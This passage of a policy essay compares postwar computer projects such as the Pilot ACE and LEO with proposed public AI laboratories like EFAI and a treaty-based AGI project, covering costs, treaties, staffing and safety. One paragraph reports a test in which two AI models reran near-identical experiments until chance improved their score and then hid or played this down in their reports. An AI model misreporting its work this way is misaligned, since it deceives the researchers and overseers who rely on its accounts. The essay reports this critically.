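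EFAI gives its members less reason to stay than CERN does. CERN's members shared an accelerator that none of them would have built alone, whereas Germany could supply EFAI's whole yearly allowance of computer time from JUPITER. An impatient member could take back its computer time and hire some of the researchers. Members could have more reason to stay if they pooled their hours into one large block that EFAI controlled, or if the laboratory produced something they used every day, such as a model for public services. If EFAI only distributes computer time among national teams, the larger members may conclude, as Italy did in 1955, that they would rather have their own.

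It would also help to set a date for reviewing whether the original reason for EFAI still holds. The seven states may find in 2031 that a European company is doing the same work better, or that good open models let them stay independent at little expense. The private partners' promises run for five years, so both sides will have to decide then whether to continue anyway. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics survived for years on money from a few large contributors after its original purpose had gone, and its staff suffered when those contributors left.

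### What the Commission means by CERN

Researchers in the European network CLAIRE were calling for a "CERN for AI" in 2018, meaning a central research facility. The European Commission uses the name differently, for its planned gigafactories. A gigafactory would have customers, and its operator would mainly need to keep the computers running and fully used. CERN has its own scientists and engineers, decides on a common programme and builds equipment that nobody sells. The seven planned gigafactories would also belong to separate groups of investors rather than form a single facility.

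The Commission could justify the gigafactories by arguing that Europe needs computing capacity more than another institute, since researchers can do little without chips. That is a good reason to build them, but not to call them CERN. The name suggests that scientists will share a programme that states govern together, and a subsidy for data centres doesn't ensure either. CFG called frontier research "the missing piece" of European policy, which would make little sense if the gigafactories already supplied it. RAISE, the Commission's virtual institute, has a research purpose but no large shared instrument.

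The comparison with CERN fits EFAI better than it fits either of them, because EFAI is planned as a laboratory backed by several governments. But private investors are to provide most of its cash, whereas CERN's founders paid for CERN themselves and didn't expect a return.

### An international AGI project

MAGIC, the proposed world monopoly on advanced AI, could not start with a small founding group, because it would need the United States and China from the beginning. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate consents.

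A rule like the computation centre's would be dangerous for MAGIC. If any ten states could bring the treaty into force, it could take effect among ten countries with no frontier developers, while frontier work continued elsewhere. MAGIC's treaty would have to name the states whose ratification it required, as CERN's named Switzerland, but this would give each of those states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and after thirty years it is still not in force.

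That treaty also offers a more hopeful precedent. Its preparatory commission in Vienna has built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments pay for the network and share its data even though the treaty has not taken effect. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until then, but the network has already made it much harder to conduct a nuclear test in secret.

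States that wanted MAGIC could begin in the same way. Before anyone ratified a ban, they could exchange information about the largest computing centres, agree on how to test dangerous models and pay for a joint staff to do the testing. Chips in a data centre are much harder to monitor from a distance than an underground explosion, so the countries that own the chips would have to let the staff in. The United States and China might refuse. If they agreed, the staff would at least have methods and experience ready when governments negotiated the ban. The staff could also change their methods as AI changed, just as CERN's engineers changed the design of their accelerator in 1952.

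## Testing whether the record applies to AI

The early computer projects can guide the founders of an AI laboratory only if two debatable assumptions hold: that historians are right about why some of the projects were late, and that building a computer then was like developing a frontier model now.

### How far the record can be trusted

Seven of the 13 early machines compared at the start came from state-run laboratories, but only one of them, the Pilot ACE, was begun in 1945 or 1946, before anyone had made a stored-program computer work. The familiar contrast between a slow state laboratory and quick universities therefore rests largely on one case. It also leaves out EDVAC, a university machine, and the IAS machine, which both took longer to build than the Pilot ACE.

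A team's start date seems to have mattered more than its employer. The four stored-program machines begun in 1945 and 1946 took an average of nearly four years to run their first program. The five begun in 1947 and 1948 took just over two. The later teams could read published designs and use types of memory that others had tested. Four of the five later machines came from state-run laboratories, so state control is unlikely to have been a serious handicap in itself. With only nine machines, one unusual project could change either average substantially.

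Historians have also studied some failures far more closely than others. Turing's fame has drawn several to NPL's letters and minutes, while few people have examined how the University of Pennsylvania ran EDVAC after 1946. Failure is a common theme in the British literature. SIGCIS's guide to that literature, *History of Computing in the UK*, includes John Hendry's 1989 study of government policy, *Innovating for Failure*. Lists of early computers have the opposite bias because they usually leave out unfinished machines, such as Couffignal's.

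Private firms failed too. Logabax went bankrupt while building Couffignal's machine, and Eckert and Mauchly had to sell their company before they could deliver a UNIVAC.

### Lyons and IBM

The catering company J. Lyons is the best private comparison with NPL. It wanted a computer for its own offices, used its own money and had no ministry to consult. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) gives the dates. The board decided in November 1947 to build a machine based on Cambridge's EDSAC. The company spent 1948 looking for a contractor but found none, so it hired an engineer, John Pinkerton, and set up its own workshop in March 1949. The machine, LEO I, ran a simple test program in February 1951.

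| | Pilot ACE | LEO I |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | State laboratory | Private company |
| Approval | March 1946 | November 1947 |
| First program | 50 months later | 39 months later |
| Dependable service | 71 months later | 73 months later |

Lyons took 11 months less to run its first program, but it started 20 months later and was copying a design. The two projects took almost the same time to reach dependable service. This comparison slightly understates Lyons's speed, because LEO was valuing the bakeries' weekly output by September 1951. The company waited until December 1953 to trust it with the regular payroll because most of the staff expected their wages every week. Times Higher Education's *Rise and fall of pioneer who made payroll a piece of cake* describes payroll as LEO's first job, starting in late 1951, but *Remembering LEO* (Land, 2012) agrees that the bakery valuation came first.

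Like NPL, Lyons made the mistake of looking for an outside builder, but it corrected this sooner. After about a year it put its own engineers on the job, and they took 23 months to get a program running, compared with 26 months for NPL's combined team. This suggests that bringing designers and builders together helps no matter who owns the laboratory.

LEO was only partly a private achievement. According to the University of Warwick, Lyons helped to fund EDSAC and in return could copy parts of its design. The Computer History Museum notes that LEO also did government work, including secret ballistics calculations after hours. Private ownership did not secure LEO's future either. Lyons merged its computer business with English Electric's in 1963, and the merged business became part of ICL five years later.

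IBM let others take the first risks. *LEO I and Early Computer Development*, on the engineering history site ETHW, dates IBM's first computer, the 701, to 1952, a year after the first UNIVAC was delivered. The 701 followed the publicly funded IAS design, and the American weather service was among its early customers, as Yang points out.

No company in these cases developed a stored-program computer entirely without public research, so the record can't show how a fully private effort would have done. Private investors were not ready to pay for the first machines, as the historian Matthew Hersch says in Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026). His claim that the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support is too strong, because Colossus was built without American money.

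### The argument about British decline

Much of the British evidence comes from people trying to explain why Britain lost its lead. Edgerton (1996), in *Myths of decline*, calls this habit "declinism" and argues that it starts from a false picture of Britain as hostile to science. In the mid-1950s about 44 per cent of British graduates were scientists or technologists, compared with 34 per cent in Germany and 29 per cent in France. In the mid-1960s British firms spent slightly more of their own money on research than German firms did, and 50 per cent more than French or Japanese firms.

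Edgerton attributes most of Britain's relative decline to other countries catching up. He adds that spending more on research does not reliably make an economy grow faster. If he is right, the management of one laboratory in Teddington is unlikely to explain what happened to British computer makers twenty years later.

The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Nicholas Crafts make the main opposing case. They argue that catching up can explain why Germany and France closed the gap with Britain, but not why they then overtook it. They point to weak competition and poor industrial relations, which held back productivity even in firms with good research. This is a fair reply about the whole economy, but it doesn't support the older explanation of a lack of science. In computing, it is more relevant to the government-backed merger that created ICL than to anything Darwin did.

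People at the time also had reasons to exaggerate the American threat. *The rhetoric of Americanisation* (Reid, 2007) studies how people connected with the British computer industry invoked it. Hartree did so in 1946 when he urged NPL's committee to approve ACE. Macron's talk of having "no other choice" may be sincere, but it also helps to raise money, so it is poor evidence of how far behind Europe is.

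In *Gilding Postwar Britain*, a review essay on Edgerton, Merrick notes that Edgerton is interested in the technology people use rather than in who invented it or adopted it first. By that standard the Pilot ACE did well, and it matters little that it missed the chance to be the world's first stored-program computer. The British record is therefore a more reliable guide to how to run a project than to what makes an industry succeed.

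### Companies now lead

In 1946 a government that wanted a stored-program computer could not buy one, and no company knew much more about building one than NPL did. In 2026 companies have the best models, the largest computers and most of the leading researchers, so a public laboratory has to offer something its sponsors could not get from a company.

The late 1950s match this situation more closely than 1946 does. By then Facit was competing with IBM, and Sweden's government was losing interest in designing computers because it could buy them. Public and university teams could still occasionally reach the frontier, as Manchester did with Atlas in 1962, but by then the university had spent sixteen years building machines and had Ferranti as a partner. A new laboratory such as EFAI has no such experience.

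### What a computer cost, and what a model costs

The cost of a leading project has changed even more. American consumer prices have risen about 17-fold since 1946, which puts ENIAC's full cost at about $14 million in today's money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates the cost of frontier training runs and predicts the cost of later ones. These estimates include only the share of the chips' cost that a run uses up. Buying the whole cluster costs roughly ten times as much.

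| Project | Cost in today's dollars |
|---|---|
| ORDVAC, a copy of the IAS machine (1951) | About 3 million |
| ENIAC (1945) | About 14 million |
| Development of IBM's Stretch (1961) | At least 280 million |
| Frontier training run in 2024, as estimated by Belfield | 10 million to 100 million |
| Training run for a GPT-6-class model, as he predicted in 2024 | 1 billion to 10 billion |

By his prediction, training a GPT-6-generation model would cost 70 to 700 times as much as ENIAC did. The gap is smaller relative to national income, because the American economy has grown. The share of national income spent on ENIAC in 1946 would be about $110 million today, so the training run would take a share 9 to 90 times as large.

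The speed of the cost increase may be a bigger problem for governments than its size. Between ENIAC and Stretch, the cost of a leading machine rose about twentyfold in 15 years. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that CFG cites for frontier models, the same increase takes less than two and a half years. NPL could lose two years and still afford a useful computer, but a laboratory that loses two years today may no longer be able to afford what its founders planned.

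If the models are small, a government can still afford several teams, as American agencies could in 1948. At €2 a GPU-hour, repeating DeepSeek-V3's final training run would cost about €5.6 million, less than half the cost of ENIAC.

### When the product is dangerous

If SEAC had given a wrong answer, a scientist would have had to rerun the calculation, but a very capable model could help someone attack a computer network, or could itself act in ways its developers did not intend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

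This undermines speed as a measure of success. The director of a laboratory training a powerful model needs the authority to stop work, as Darwin did when he halted the Test Assembly. His order probably prevented NPL from achieving a famous first and looks like a blunder, but a similar order might be the best decision an AI laboratory's director ever makes. Hastings-Woodhouse warns in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* that a government project without enough caution or security could do more damage to national security than leaving development to companies.

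The Pilot ACE, a smaller first version, was a good guide to what a larger ACE would do. But AI developers, as Belfield notes, often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. Although a small model is still worth building, its good behaviour is weak evidence that a much larger one will be safe.

### Research agents and the staffing lesson

The early laboratories depended on a few people who were hard to replace. AI agents now do some of the work of AI researchers, so a public laboratory might need fewer researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per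 cent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. EFAI could therefore use agents to monitor a long run overnight, but would still need engineers to make its models run well on unfamiliar supercomputers.

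Original research is harder for AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, largely by adapting earlier work. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and hid or played down this fact in their reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still failed to match it.

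These results come from one task and may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the length will roughly triple before EFAI opens in spring 2027.

For now, agents ease the shortage of people for routine work and make good judgement more valuable. Colebrook, who saw that two groups should work together, would be as hard to replace now as he was in 1948. CNRS trusted Couffignal's reputation and didn't check his progress. A laboratory that accepts its agents' reports without repeating the experiments could make a similar mistake much faster.

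Agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. If 200 people at EFAI did the same for 220 working days a year, the bill would be:

200 × 2,400 × 220 ≈ $106 million

That is about half of EFAI's likely annual budget, and more than its salaries. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. EFAI would lose money if it made that trade permanently, because cutting 80 of its 200 staff would save €24 million a year, while agents for the remaining 120 would cost about $63 million. Cheaper open models might change this calculation. Otherwise EFAI would be buying its research tools from the companies it was meant to make Europe less dependent on, and another export order like the one in June could cut off access mid-project.

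### Other precedents

Advocates of a large public AI project more often compare it with the Manhattan Project than with early computers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did so in 2024. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) reports that Rick Stevens, one of the Genesis Mission's main architects, has compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project and its ambition to the Apollo programme. Others use the comparison as a warning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that an American national project would alarm other countries, and that it would be "very dangerous" and unlikely to succeed.

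The Manhattan Project shows what a government can do with a clear goal, wartime powers and almost unlimited money. It pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, so it is a poor argument for backing one technical approach. The government also already employed or could recruit most of the leading physicists, whereas the leading AI researchers now work for a few companies, as the economist Sebastien Laye points out in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He prefers the model of the 2020 vaccine programme, in which government set goals and paid companies to meet them, which is closer to Lockspeiser's order for the Ferranti Mark I.

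Some people propose the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American bomb laboratories after the war, as a model for AI. James Erwin, of the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, argues against them in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He says the commission put weapons before electricity and lied about the dangers of its tests. The commission also both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split those jobs in the 1970s. A state that owns an AI laboratory should likewise have a separate body judge the safety of its models. Erwin's broader claim that state control stifles innovation fits computing poorly, since the commission helped pay for the IAS machine and its laboratories ordered LARC and Stretch.

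Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the nuclear comparison and wants AI to follow the Human Genome Project, the only one of these precedents that had to compete with a private rival. Celera entered the race in 1998, eight years after the public project began. The public laboratories sped up and kept releasing their data daily, which Celera could also use. The two sides announced draft sequences together in 2000. EFAI could learn from this how to stay open while competing with a company. But the genome was a fixed target that both sides could recognise when they reached it, and publishing it did not give anyone a dangerous technology.

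Each comparison leaves out something important. The early computer projects are the best guide to organising engineers around an unreliable new technology, but they are of little help on safety, where the Atomic Energy Commission's mistakes are more instructive.

### Which lessons hold

The lessons about how people work together hold up best, because they depend least on what the machine costs or can do.

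| Lesson from the early computers | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put designers and engineers under one authority | Survives | Lyons and NPL both made progress only after doing so |
| Build a small version first | Survives | It is still cheap, though it reveals less about the dangers of a large one |
| Pay in stages until something works | Survives | Nobody can reliably price an untried kind of AI in advance |
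| Start a shared laboratory with a few willing states | Survives | Treaties and budgets still cause delay, though the evidence is only a few cases |
| Give good staff another project to work on | Survives | Agents can't yet replace their judgement |
| Fund several independent teams | Weakens | Governments can afford this for small models but hardly at the frontier, where racing is also dangerous |
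| Find a sponsor with a deadline | Weakens | Deadlines helped SEAC, but could cut safety tests short |
| Publish the design | Weakens | Openness still helps research, but some methods and weights could be dangerous |
| Expect a modest public budget to reach the frontier | Fails | Companies now lead and spend far more |
| Judge a laboratory by how soon it finishes | Fails | A powerful model can do harm if its developers hurry |

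Whether a deadline helps an AI laboratory depends on what the sponsor wants. A deadline from a weather service that needs a better forecasting model by a certain winter would probably help, because the service can keep using its existing forecasts if the new model is late. A government that has promised to reach AGI before a rival has no such fallback, and it would have a strong reason to ignore a bad test result. Founders who want a deadline to discipline their work would therefore do better with a sponsor that can tolerate a delay.
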